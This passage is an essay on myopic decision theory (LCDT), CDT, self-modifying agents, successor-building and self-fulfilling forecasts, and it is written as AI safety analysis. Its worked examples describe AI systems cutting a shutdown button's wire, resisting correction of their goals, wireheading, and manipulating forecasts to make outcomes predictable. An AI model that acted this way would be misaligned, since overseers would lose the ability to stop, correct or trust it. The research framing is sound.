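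Assuming that everyone is hostile works worst when people have interests in common. Under either Nash variant, the man at the door would expect his colleague to keep it shut whatever he did. He would value asking at −1 and keeping quiet at 0, so he would say nothing and miss out on her likely help, as he would under LCDT.

Researchers who train several AI systems together have met the same difficulty. In adversarial training, one system learns to minimise another's reward, which exposes weaknesses that the second can learn to correct. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that this works in zero-sum games but fails in cooperative ones, because the adversary can always spoil the game by refusing to cooperate. The paper calls this self-sabotage, since the adversary acts against the incentives it would have in the original game. Suppose two friends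 both gain by carrying a table together, but a man who lifts his end alone strains his back. If he trains with a partner who always lets go, he learns only to leave tables where they are, and not how to carry one with a friend who is clumsy but willing.

Assuming hostility can also make an agent more dangerous to the people around it. Suppose a machine is doing work worth 10 to an AI system, and a technician can stop it by pressing a button. She will press it with probability 0.01, and the system can cut the button's wire at a loss of 1. Under CDT and LCDT, leaving the wire alone is worth 9.9 and cutting it is worth 9, so the system leaves it alone. Under Nash CDT, the system expects her to press the button, so leaving the wire alone is worth 0 and the system cuts it. Under Nash LCDT, cutting the wire is also worth 9, and leaving it alone is worth at most 9 because the technician is assumed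 to be hostile. Both Nash variants give the system a reason to disable the button, but not to deceive her about it, since it does not expect to win her over.

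## The agent's own later choices and the successors it builds

An agent's later choices are also causal descendants of its earlier ones. A woman who buys bricks on Monday expects to lay them on Tuesday, and the bricks would be a waste of money if she did not. Under ordinary CDT, she predicts her Tuesday choice just as she would predict a bricklayer's. The expected utility formula stays the same, except that *b* now stands for her own later choice.

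She can also influence that choice by setting an alarm or writing herself a note. Either one makes her more likely to do the work, and CDT counts this as a benefit of the alarm or the note.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Planning gets harder when the later self will want something different. Suppose the seller can walk to market by a long road or by a short road that passes an inn. In the morning she wants to get to market. By the time she reaches the inn, she will be tired and care more about a drink.

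| Plan | Utility by her morning preferences | Utility by her preferences at the inn |
|---|---|---|
| Long road | 6 | – |
| Short road, walk past the inn | 10 | 4 |
| Short road, stop at the inn | 0 | 7 |

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes she will carry it out. She takes the short road expecting 10, but stops at the inn and gets 0 by the preferences she had that morning.

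A sophisticated chooser first works out what she would do at the inn. She would stop there, which makes the short road worth 0, so she takes the long road, which is worth 6. This is backward induction with her later self as the last player.

A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it. She takes the short road, walks past the inn because that was the plan, and gets 10.

An agent that follows CDT and predicts itself accurately makes the sophisticated choice. It can't just decide to be resolute, because it will apply CDT again at the inn, where stopping has a utility of 7 and walking past has a utility of 4. But the seller can leave her purse at home, so that she can't buy a drink and will walk past. Suppose this lowers her utility by 1, because she also goes without lunch. The short road then has a utility of 9, so CDT recommends leaving the purse behind.

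LCDT does not, because it cuts the link from the purse to her later choice. Let *r* be the probability that her prior gives to leaving the purse at home. In her model, she walks past the inn with probability *r* whether or not she has the purse. The short road is worth 10*r* with the purse and 10*r* − 1 without it, so she always takes the purse. If *r* is below 0.6, she chooses the long road, as a sophisticated chooser with no way to bind herself would. If *r* is above 0.6, she sets off down the short road with her purse and ends up in the inn, like the naive chooser.

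### Long projects under LCDT

An LCDT agent cannot plan to influence its later choices, but it can still base its plans on what it expects those choices to be. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent that takes the first step towards building a paperclip factory because its prior assigns some probability to its later self continuing the work.

Suppose laying the foundations costs 1 and a finished factory is worth 10. The factory needs both the foundations and a day's work later. If *q* is the fixed probability that the agent's later self does that work, laying the foundations is worth 10*q* − 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. The agent starts building if *q* is above 0.1.

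In the iterated imitation problem, an early wrong answer helps the agent only by changing what the human does later, so an LCDT agent expects no benefit from it. The foundations are useful because they hold up the walls, and LCDT keeps that causal link. For the same reason, the agent would sharpen its tools for the next day, since sharp tools get more done. It would not leave itself a reminder to use them, because a reminder works only by changing a later choice.

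In the comments, Steven Byrnes described how the agent's plans depend on its prior. If the designers give it the fixed belief that it will do nothing after the present decision, then *q* is 0, the foundations are worth −1, and the agent never starts a project that needs a second step. It could still plant a tree that needs no tending. If its prior is instead that it will keep making decisions much as it does now, *q* might be 0.9. The foundations are then worth 8, and the agent lays them, expecting to finish the job.

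One of the LCDT authors agreed with this account but added that no other agent, such as a human builder, can come between the first step and the result. He also accepted that the prior mattered here, though it had made no difference in the test problems.

Longer projects require a more confident prior. If the factory needs ten further steps and the prior assigns each a probability of 0.8, regardless of what came before, the chance of finishing is only about 0.11 and the foundations are barely worth laying. Shimi and Hubinger noted that such plans depend on a strong belief that the later self will do its part. They suggested that anyone who wanted to rule out these plans could start by identifying which priors allow them.

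Byrnes saw a difficulty in ruling out long-term plans, because useful thinking also takes many steps, such as gathering background knowledge and looking at a problem from several sides. An agent that expects to stop for good in a tenth of a second has no reason to look anything up, while one that expects to carry on will think things through but will also start factories. A prior that makes the agent useful therefore brings back the long-term planning that myopia was supposed to remove.

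Designers might try a compromise, such as a prior under which the agent works for another hour and then stops. That would leave room for a lot of thought, but it would in effect limit how far ahead the agent plans. Shimi and Hubinger turned to LCDT partly because they did not know where to set such a limit.

The author who replied to Byrnes accepted that this was a problem for an LCDT agent that solves problems directly. Holtman also expected such an agent to be very bad at planning over many steps, to a degree that depends on the prior. The author again proposed having the agent imitate HCH, because the humans in the simulation can do the long-term thinking. This helps only if the agent does not have to decide at each step how to continue the simulation. If it does, its prior over its later choices matters again.

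### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent with access to its own program can change its later choices more thoroughly than by leaving a purse at home. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied an agent whose every action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. They assumed that the agent could make any change to itself at any time, so that a proof that it would not make harmful changes would also cover agents with less power over themselves.

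What the agent does depends on how it values the future. Let *u* be its present utility function and *u′* the one it will have after the action. Let π be its present policy and π′ the one it will have after the action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three values for an action:

hedonistic: E[*u′* + γV(π)]

ignorant: E[*u* + γV(π)]

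realistic: E[*u* + γV(π′)]

The first term in each formula is the utility of the next result, and V is the value of everything after that if the agent follows the policy in brackets. A hedonistic agent judges each result by the utility function it will have at the time. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge the whole future by their present utility function, but the ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy, while the realistic agent predicts what its changed self would do.

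The paper's example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. The change takes effect after the current move. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the program earns an average reward of 0.5 per move while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it stops trying.

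| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent will rate every position as perfect after the command, and it counts that as success. The ignorant agent still wants to win at chess, but it expects to play just as well afterwards, so it has no reason to avoid the command. The realistic agent foresees that it would play badly. By its present standards, the command is worth 0.5 for the current move and 0.9 × 1 for the rest of the game.

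Everitt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. A hedonistic agent can always do best by giving itself a utility function that assigns the top score to every outcome. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its imaginary success, and people might struggle to stop it. An ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent changes itself only in ways that leave its actual choices just as good by its original utility function.

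The realistic agent plans like a sophisticated chooser who follows CDT, and the ignorant agent plans like a naive one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that a realistic agent would not modify itself if it made only changes that were strict improvements. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. Their agent can break ties in any way and still makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its program to run faster. The designers therefore do not need to penalise self-modification in the utility function, and such a penalty could also rule out useful changes.

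The guarantee is only as good as the agent's original goal. A realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant it to learn its goals from people over time, it may modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect it. It covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the game to make it report wins.

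Like the ignorant agent, an LCDT agent does not expect a change to itself to affect what it does later. This indifference did no harm in the test problems, because the agent had nothing else to gain by changing itself. But Collman suggested that an LCDT agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because in its model its later self would go on acting as before. Hubinger replied that the agent would then do so in training too, where its designers could correct it.

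### The successor that a CDT agent would build

Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations depend on its acts in the world, not on changes to its own program. This assumption fails if someone reads the program and reacts to it. A CDT agent may then have good reason to replace itself with a successor that does not follow CDT.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and expects to face Newcomb's problem later that day. What it should write depends on when the predictor examines it. If the predictor reads the program at 8, what the agent writes at 7 affects the prediction. If the predictor read it at 6, nothing the agent writes can change the prediction. For this second case, let *p* again be the probability that the million is in the opaque box. Suppose also that the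 predictor makes no mistakes.

| When the predictor reads the program | Value of a successor that takes one box | Value of a successor that takes both |
|---|---|---|
| After seven | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Before seven | $1,000,000*p* | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 |

The agent therefore writes a successor, called Son-of-CDT, that takes one box if the prediction rests on a reading after seven, and both boxes if it rests on an earlier one. A predictor that read the program at six could foresee the rewriting and would predict that the successor will take both boxes. It would leave the opaque box empty, so the successor would win only $1,000. The agent at seven can foresee this, but it doesn't count the prediction as something it can change.

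The same rule also applies when someone else's choice matches or anticipates the agent's. Suppose the successor faces an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The successor cooperates if the copy was made after seven and defects if it was made before. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any further agents the successor builds will keep the original cut-off. If it builds one at noon, that agent will still take one box when the prediction is based on a reading at ten.

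An agent that can't rewrite itself has to use cruder methods. Suppose the predictor visits at half past seven and the agent chooses at eight. At seven, a CDT agent would pay $100 for an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes the transparent box, because it expects to gain the million. At eight, if someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for another $100, the agent accepts, because it can then collect the extra $1,000. If the predictor foresaw this too, the opaque box is empty and the agent finishes with $800, instead of the $1,000 it would have had if it had never hired anyone.

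Arbital presents this as a reason to reject CDT. The agent's utilities have not changed between seven and eight, yet it pays to bind itself and then pays to undo the binding. The article instead defends logical decision theory (LDT), on which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure wherever that output matters, including in other people's predictions of it. An LDT agent takes one box no matter when the prediction was made, and it has no need to bind itself or build a different successor.

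A defender of CDT can answer that how to choose at eight and how to prepare at seven are separate questions. The article quotes the philosopher James Joyce on a woman who takes the extra thousand and finds no million. She can wish she had been the sort of person who refuses the thousand, because such people get better options, and still be right to take it given the options she has. On this view, building a successor that takes one box is a sensible way to get better options, but it does not show that taking both boxes is a mistake.

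The loss in the assistant case also depends on surprise. If the agent had foreseen the second offer, it would have kept its first $100 or looked for an assistant who could not be sent away. Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance example, in which the agent chooses boxes and then faces a further choice, does not rely on surprise. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains his argument from this example, which uses the natural principle that nobody should choose an act that they know will leave them worse off than some identifiable alternative. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences, and that CDT violates the sequential version. If he is right, causal decision theorists can't rely on the principle for single acts without explaining why sequences are different.

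### Can other agents exploit the successor?

A successor that does well in Newcomb's problem may still do badly in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A CDT agent responding to a proposal accepts any positive offer, because refusing would leave it with nothing. When it makes the proposal, it offers the least it expects the other player to accept.

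In an online exchange with Michael Cohen in 2018, Yudkowsky argued that an LDT agent could take nearly everything from a CDT agent in this game, and from any successor the CDT agent built. The LDT agent adopts a policy of refusing any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent predicts this and treats it as a fact about the world. It expects a successor that never offers more than $5 to get nothing and one that offers $9.99 to keep a cent, so it builds the one that offers $9.99.

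The LDT agent holds out only because it predicts that the CDT agent will reason this way. If the CDT agent were going to build a stubborn successor no matter what, holding out would gain the LDT agent nothing. But the CDT agent does not believe that its choice of successor controls a policy the LDT agent formed by simulating the CDT agent. It therefore builds a successor with the same weakness, and the successor sees no reason to remove it.

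*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar weakness in a problem called Retro Blackmail, in which a researcher inspects an agent's original source code to work out whether it would pay if blackmailed. According to the paper, a CDT agent would not remove this weakness even if it could change itself before the inspection, because the researcher examines the original code, and no later rewriting has any causal effect on what that code would do.

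Cohen asked whether a CDT agent that could freely rewrite itself, and had no rivals yet, could make itself impossible to exploit before any appeared. Yudkowsky said it could not, for the reason just given. Cohen was not convinced that "Son-of-CDT" named a single kind of agent, because a CDT agent would build whatever successor it expected to do best, and that depends on which other agents it expects the successor to meet. If a future LDT agent would treat some possible successor fairly, the CDT agent would build that successor.

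The LDT agent would therefore have to treat all possible successors badly, and Cohen doubted that anyone could say which agents those were. A CDT agent's actions affect almost everything that comes after it. If every later agent counted as its successor, one human causal decision theorist in the past would be enough to condemn everyone since. Yudkowsky answered that CDT agents would tend to build the same particular algorithm, with properties as definite as CDT's own. Another participant pointed out that the LDT agent would also need to know the successor's history, which the successor might be able to hide.

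The cut-off at seven helps locate the disagreement. If the LDT agent forms its policy by reading the finished successor, building a stubborn one affects that policy, and CDT counts the effect. Yudkowsky's argument needs the LDT agent to reason from the original CDT agent instead, and to keep its policy whatever successor it meets. It can do this if it knows enough about where the successor came from, but if it guesses wrong, refusing a stubborn successor leaves both of them with nothing. Arbital acknowledges that two LDT agents could also end up with nothing if both tried to commit first, and that nobody has yet derived from first principles how they should divide the money.

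Cohen also raised an objection that did not depend on bargaining theory. He thought that if the first very powerful AI system followed CDT and shared its makers' goals, it would prevent any rival capable of exploiting it from emerging. Yudkowsky thought CDT might be good enough for a first system with a limited task, as long as the system considered only a narrow range of events and could not freely rewrite itself.

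## Equilibrium: when beliefs about others must match what they do

In the market example, the seller following LCDT went west because her prior poorly predicted her own behaviour. After a few weeks of trading, she could correct that prior from her records.

Suppose she revises the prior after every trip so that it predicts whatever she did last. After going west, she expects to go west again. The rival goes east with probability 0.2 whichever trip she makes, so going east now looks better, and she goes east. She then revises the prior to predict east, which leaves the rival's probability at 0.2, so she goes east again. Her prior now matches her choice, which makes it self-consistent, and she earns 8 on average, as she would under CDT.

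In general, a prior that is certain of the act *a\** is self-consistent if, out of all the acts *a* open to the agent, *a\** has the highest value of

Σ P(*b* | *a\**) U(*a*, *b*)

CDT uses P(*b* | *a*) instead, because the other agent responds to the act the chooser actually takes. The seller goes east under both formulas because her rival responds the same way to either trip. The formulas can give different answers when the other agent would respond differently to each act.

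### Two firms and one price

Two firms sell the same product. The price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. One firm, the leader, chooses its output *a*. The other firm, the follower, sees this and then chooses its own output *b*. The follower earns *b*(120 − *a* − *b*), so its best reply is

*b* = (120 − *a*) / 2

A CDT leader takes this reply into account. Its profit is *a*(120 − *a*)/2, which is highest when *a* is 60. The follower then produces 30. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome.

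An LCDT leader treats the follower's output as fixed. If *m* is the leader's average output under its prior, it expects the follower to make 60 − *m*/2, and its own best output is

*a* = 30 + *m*/4

The prior is self-consistent when *a* equals *m*, which happens only at 40. The follower also makes 40. This is the Cournot outcome, the equilibrium the two firms would reach if they chose at the same time.

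| Leader | Leader's output | Follower's output | Price | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 900 |
| LCDT, prior of 60 | 45 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1,688 | 1,406 |
| LCDT, self-consistent prior | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

A leader that starts with a prior of 60 and revises it after each decision makes 45, then 41.25, then about 40.3. Each revision leaves the leader a quarter as far from 40 as before, so it approaches 40 from any starting point.

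Revising the prior helps the seller, but it lowers the leader's earnings even as it makes the leader's expectations more accurate. With a prior of 60, the leader expects to earn 2,025 but earns 1,688. Once its expectations are correct, it earns 1,600. A leader with the absurd prior that it would produce 120 would do best of all. It would expect the follower to produce nothing, so it would choose 60 and earn the full 1,800, although it expected 3,600.

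An output of 60 is the leader's best choice only because the follower sees it and cuts back. If the follower were going to make 30 regardless, the leader would do better with 45. An LCDT leader has no reason to overproduce to pressure the follower, so the firms' combined profit is 3,200 instead of 2,700, and their customers pay more.

The Nash variants do worse here. If a hostile follower could flood the market and push the price to zero, every output would be worthless under both variants. If the follower's factory can make at most 60, making 60 is the most harmful reply to any output, so it doesn't matter whether the follower sees the leader's output first. Under either variant, the leader makes 30 and expects to earn 900. The real follower would reply by making 45, so the leader would earn 1,350.

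### When the prior never settles

Revising the prior doesn't always give an agent a reason to prefer one option. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, a follower sees the choice and copies it, and the agent earns 1 if the two choices differ. A CDT agent knows it will earn nothing either way, so it is indifferent.

An LCDT agent whose prior assigns probability 1 to left expects the follower to go left, so it goes right. If it then revises its prior to assign probability 1 to right, it goes left, and it keeps switching as long as it revises its prior this way. So no prior that assigns probability 1 to one act is self-consistent.

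With a prior of 50:50, the agent expects to get ½ from either act. It is indifferent, so it could toss a coin, which would match the prior. But it still gets 0 every time. The agent is right about how often it and the follower each go left, but it wrongly treats the two choices as independent when one is a copy of the other. Averaging over all its past choices doesn't help either. The agent would then keep picking whichever side it had used less, so its record would approach an even split while it still got 0 each time.

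The LCDT leader at 40, by contrast, sees nothing that contradicts its expectations. It expects the follower to make 40, and the follower does. Its decision model also implies that the follower would still make 40 if the leader made 60. The follower would actually make 30, but the leader never makes 60 and so never sees the difference. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which all the players do as well as they can given their beliefs, and nothing that happens in play proves those beliefs wrong. A firm that was mistaken about its rival could find out by making 60 once. An LCDT leader gains nothing from doing so, because it already knows the follower's real response function and leaves it out when it decides.

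### The penalty kick

In the comments on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman, Shimi and Collman discussed whether an LCDT agent would choose at random when it should. Holtman's example was the robot footballer, which shoots from close range and kicks better to the left. They gave no figures, but suppose the robot's chances of scoring are as follows.

| | Keeper goes left | Keeper goes right |
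|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Holtman first argued that a reasonable prior would assign most of the probability to the robot kicking left. The keeper in the robot's model would therefore tend to go left, and the robot would kick right to surprise him. Holtman considered this a form of deception, which LCDT was supposed to prevent.

Shimi replied that the two move simultaneously, so LCDT has no link to cut. Holtman added a correction to his comment. Shimi also doubted that the surprise kick was deceptive, since it would openly show what the robot wanted.

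Collman thought the robot would mostly kick left with or without LCDT's changes to the model, because that is the Nash equilibrium. In equilibrium, with the figures above, the robot kicks left with probability 0.6, the keeper goes left with probability 0.6, and the robot scores with probability 0.66.

But against that keeper, the robot would score just as often by always kicking right as by mixing. Holtman explained that he had been thinking of an agent that works out a single best act. To get equilibrium play, designers would need an agent that can choose a random policy, and repeated games in which the keeper notices and exploits a predictable kicker. A keeper who learned that the robot always kicked right would hold its scoring rate to 0.3.

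A robot that fears being found out is worried about how today's kick will affect the keeper's later choices, and LCDT removes that effect from the model. Holtman thought an LCDT agent might still play the equilibrium if its prior assumed that everyone did. With these figures, such a prior would permit the right mixture but would not require it. Under the random prior he suggested, the robot would favour its stronger side, and a keeper who knew it used LCDT could always go left, cutting the robot's chance of scoring to 0.5.

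LCDT assumes that the other agent cannot respond to the act, which is true of this keeper but false of the follower who copies the agent.

### Plans made in advance and plans that respond

Researchers who study games played over time, such as races or competition between firms, distinguish two kinds of Nash equilibrium by what the players can see. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player's actions depend only on the state of the game at the start. In a feedback equilibrium, every player sees the current state before each action. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats the two as opposite extremes.

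If a player did something unexpected, the other players would carry on with their planned acts in an open-loop equilibrium, but in a feedback equilibrium they would see the new state and respond to it. If the leader's output is the state that the follower sees, the feedback equilibrium is the Stackelberg outcome of 60 and 30, and the open-loop equilibrium is the Cournot outcome of 40 and 40. An LCDT leader with a self-consistent prior therefore reasons as if the game were open-loop, even though the real follower sees its output.

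According to *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024), the open-loop and feedback approaches lead to the same course of events when there is a single decision-maker and nothing unforeseen happens. With several players and a game that is not zero-sum, they generally differ even without surprises. For example, a racing driver using the feedback approach might move across the track to make the car behind brake, while an open-loop driver, who treats the other car's path as fixed, would see no reason to.

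Open-loop players can sometimes respond to random events. In *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic N-player differential games* (2026), their actions may depend on all the random events so far, but not on future ones. A firm in such a game could plan to cut its output after a storm, but if it departed from its plan, its rivals would still follow theirs.

A feedback equilibrium is more robust to a player's mistake than an open-loop equilibrium, which does not adjust when the state changes. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) notes that a feedback equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that each player's strategy remains a best reply from whatever state the game reaches.

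*Optimal policies for environmental assets under spatial heterogeneity and global awareness* (2025) calls the open-loop players in its model "myopic" because their plans do not reflect how agents react as the environment changes. LCDT is myopic in a similar sense, but an open-loop player still plans all its own acts together. In the paperclip factory example, it would choose to lay the foundations and finish the building as a single plan, worth 10 − 1 = 9. An LCDT agent can only predict its own later work. It also chooses again at every step, so it can respond to changes in the state.

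### Stable models and optimal models

The leader's problem also arises in machine learning. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies cases like this, in which a prediction influences the outcome it is about. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data whenever its predictions drift. But the new model also changes people's behaviour, which changes the next round of data.

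Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. A stable model corresponds to LCDT with a self-consistent prior, and an optimal one corresponds to CDT. Retraining corresponds to revising the prior.

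They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of constants, the forecaster picks a number θ and announces that the coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ. The true probability is then 0.7 + 0.2θ. The forecaster's loss is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails).

| Forecast | θ | Announced probability | True probability | Expected loss |
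|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is accurate. The optimal forecast overstates the chance of heads, but announcing it makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict. The gain from greater predictability is larger than the loss from being slightly wrong. In the general version, the probability of heads in this case is 0.5 + μ + εθ. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). These are equal only if ε is 0, which means the forecast has no effect on the coin.

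Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much a small change in the model can change the data. The loss function's curvature is at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change. If the data react too strongly to the model to meet this condition, or the loss function lacks the required shape, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, much like the LCDT agent with a follower that copies it.

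They also prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. Ignoring people's reactions therefore does little harm when those reactions are slight. The bound is looser when people react strongly, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They developed methods that look for the optimal model directly.

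The comparison with the two firms is especially close when people change their behaviour to get a more favourable prediction. For example, a bank publishes a rule for granting loans, and applicants then adjust details such as how many lines of credit they have open. The bank moves first, like the leading firm, and Perdomo and colleagues show that its Stackelberg choice is the performatively optimal rule. A bank that keeps refitting its rule to the latest applicants, without considering how they will respond to the new one, may settle on something like the Cournot outcome.

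### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Maximizing forecast accuracy is a worrying goal for a system that many people trust. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a program that predicts a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. If investors trust the program enough, the company goes bankrupt and the program receives full reward for accuracy.

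The bank whose customers read a forecast shows how the incentive works when the forecaster can announce any probability. Suppose that if it gives the bank a probability *p* of surviving, the true probability becomes

f(*p*) = 0.05 + 0.85*p*

This agrees with the earlier figures for the two confident forecasts. If forecasts are again scored by squared error, the forecaster does best by saying that survival is impossible.

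| Announced chance of survival | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 1/3 is accurate after people read it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, because f(*p*) = *p*. Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster with no influence on an event gets the best expected score only by announcing its real belief. That guarantee fails once the forecast affects the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that every strictly proper rule has cases in which the only fixed point is not the best-scoring forecast. Under fairly general assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

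Treutlein and Hudson's *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* models a forecaster that knows its forecast affects the world but does not choose the forecast for that effect. The model is a game between two parts of the system. One part announces *p* and tries to match the system's belief *q*, and the other sets *q* and tries to match f(*p*). The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the fixed points. If the announcing part instead moves first and takes the other's reply into account, the result is the best-scoring forecast, as with the leader and the follower.

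The "stop gradient" of the title is a programming device that produces the simultaneous version. Training usually adjusts a system to raise its score. The device makes the calculation treat f(*p*) as a constant, so the system adjusts its forecast to fit the world while ignoring how the forecast affects the world. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 and keeps announcing its updated belief announces 0.475, then about 0.454, and slowly approaches 1/3.

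Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to prefer this kind of forecaster. People get its real beliefs, which are a better basis for decisions, and it does not choose among fixed points to serve its own aims. But an honest forecast can still do harm. With no forecast, the bank would have survived with probability 0.85. The honest forecast lowers this to 1/3, so the customers would have been better off without it.

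There may also be several fixed points. Suppose an LCDT forecaster can only say that the bank will survive or that it will fail. The bank survives with probability 0.9 if the forecast is "survive" and fails with probability 0.95 if the forecast is "fail", so a prior that assigns probability 1 to either forecast is self-consistent. The forecaster settles on "survive" if its initial prior gives that forecast a probability above about 0.53, and on "fail" if the probability is lower. Its initial prior therefore strongly affects whether the bank survives, even though the forecaster has no preference about the outcome.

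Reducing each forecaster's influence also reduces the incentive. In Treutlein and Hudson's model of a prediction market, the published forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by how much capital each trader has. Traders with little weight can hardly affect the published forecast, so they do best by being nearly accurate. If every trader has little weight, the published forecast is also close to a fixed point. A few traders with large weights could still distort it.

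A forecaster might learn to ignore its influence without being specially designed to. If it learns only from past events, which its forecasts could not have changed, it gains nothing in training by trying to influence them. However, Treutlein and Hudson warn that designers could accidentally restore the incentive to influence events by trying several training methods and keeping the one with the best total score. This might select a system that had learned to make the world more predictable.

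*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, suggests building forecasters that ignore how their predictions influence other agents, possibly by using LCDT. It is hard to train a system to reason this way. A forecaster that ignores its influence and one that would use it may fit past data equally well, because neither could have influenced that data. Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to control which decision theory a model learns.

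A different approach is to ask for a forecast about a world in which no such forecaster exists, as with the blank screen. But designers can only give a model observations, such as a news report that nobody has built one, and cannot directly stipulate that the report is true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that if the observations are unlikely enough, the model's most probable explanation may be that a powerful and hostile AI faked them. The model would then predict what that AI would do next.

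The problem came up again in April 2026 in Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research. The post proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from a system that cares only about rewards it will receive soon. For example, to forecast a November election in August, the system predicts its September answer, which will predict its October answer, which will predict the election result. Each month's answer determines the reward for the previous month's, and the election result determines the reward for October's, so the system never waits more than a month for a reward.

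Arun noted that self-fulfilling forecasts are a risk here, as in any forecasting scheme, and gave an example. Several AI companies ask a system whether their competitors will remain cautious over the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, so they all speed up, and the forecast comes true largely because they read it. The danger could be greater if the system also acted between forecasts.

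Arun mentioned LCDT forecasters as a possible remedy, but wrote that they have their own problems and would at least need modification. Each forecast in the chain is about the system's own next forecast, which LCDT would also hold fixed using a prior. If that prior were wrong in a consistent direction, the error could enter at every step. Arun expected training to correct biases of this general kind, because each step would penalise them.

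Even a self-consistent prior would not solve the companies' problem. If they would stay cautious after a forecast of caution and race after a forecast of a race, either forecast would be accurate once published. An LCDT forecaster would have no reason to steer them towards a race, but it could still forecast one and thereby cause it.

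## Contradictions, side effects and unlabelled agents

A self-consistent prior corrects an LCDT agent's predictions only for the act it takes. For its other acts, the model may still predict something impossible. In the comments beneath *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Byrnes asked how the agent could treat a person's decision as independent of an act that changes which options the person has. Shimi replied that the agent also averages over the options, using the same prior over its own act.

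### The burned kite

Collman tested this answer with an example. A man is flying a kite, and an LCDT agent can either remark on the lovely day or burn the kite. The man can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. Suppose that he would do each of these with probability 1/3 if he still had the kite, and that he could only gesticulate if he had lost it. If the agent's prior gives burning a probability of 0.1, the probability that he gesticulates is

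0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

and the probability that he moves the kite is 0.6. The agent uses these figures for both of its acts. When it considers burning the kite, its model therefore contains a heap of ash and a man who is probably still flying it. Collman asked what the agent was supposed to imagine. Perhaps the man's movements would do nothing, or perhaps the attempt to burn the kite would fail.

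The seller's false belief about her rival is less strange. She assumes he will ignore where she goes, which is only a mistake about how he thinks, and some other rival might really behave that way. The agent that burns the kite has to believe that the man can fly a kite when he doesn't have one, which is impossible for anyone.

Collman concluded that almost any act with consequences changes, at least slightly, what somebody can later do. Even the tree that an LCDT agent plants for shade gives people something to climb or cut down. An agent that consistently believed it had no effect on anyone's options would therefore have to believe it had no effect on anything, and would have no reason to prefer one act to another. Otherwise, its model would contradict itself. For example, the model might assign a 99% probability to the kite no longer existing and an 80% probability to the man still flying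 it.

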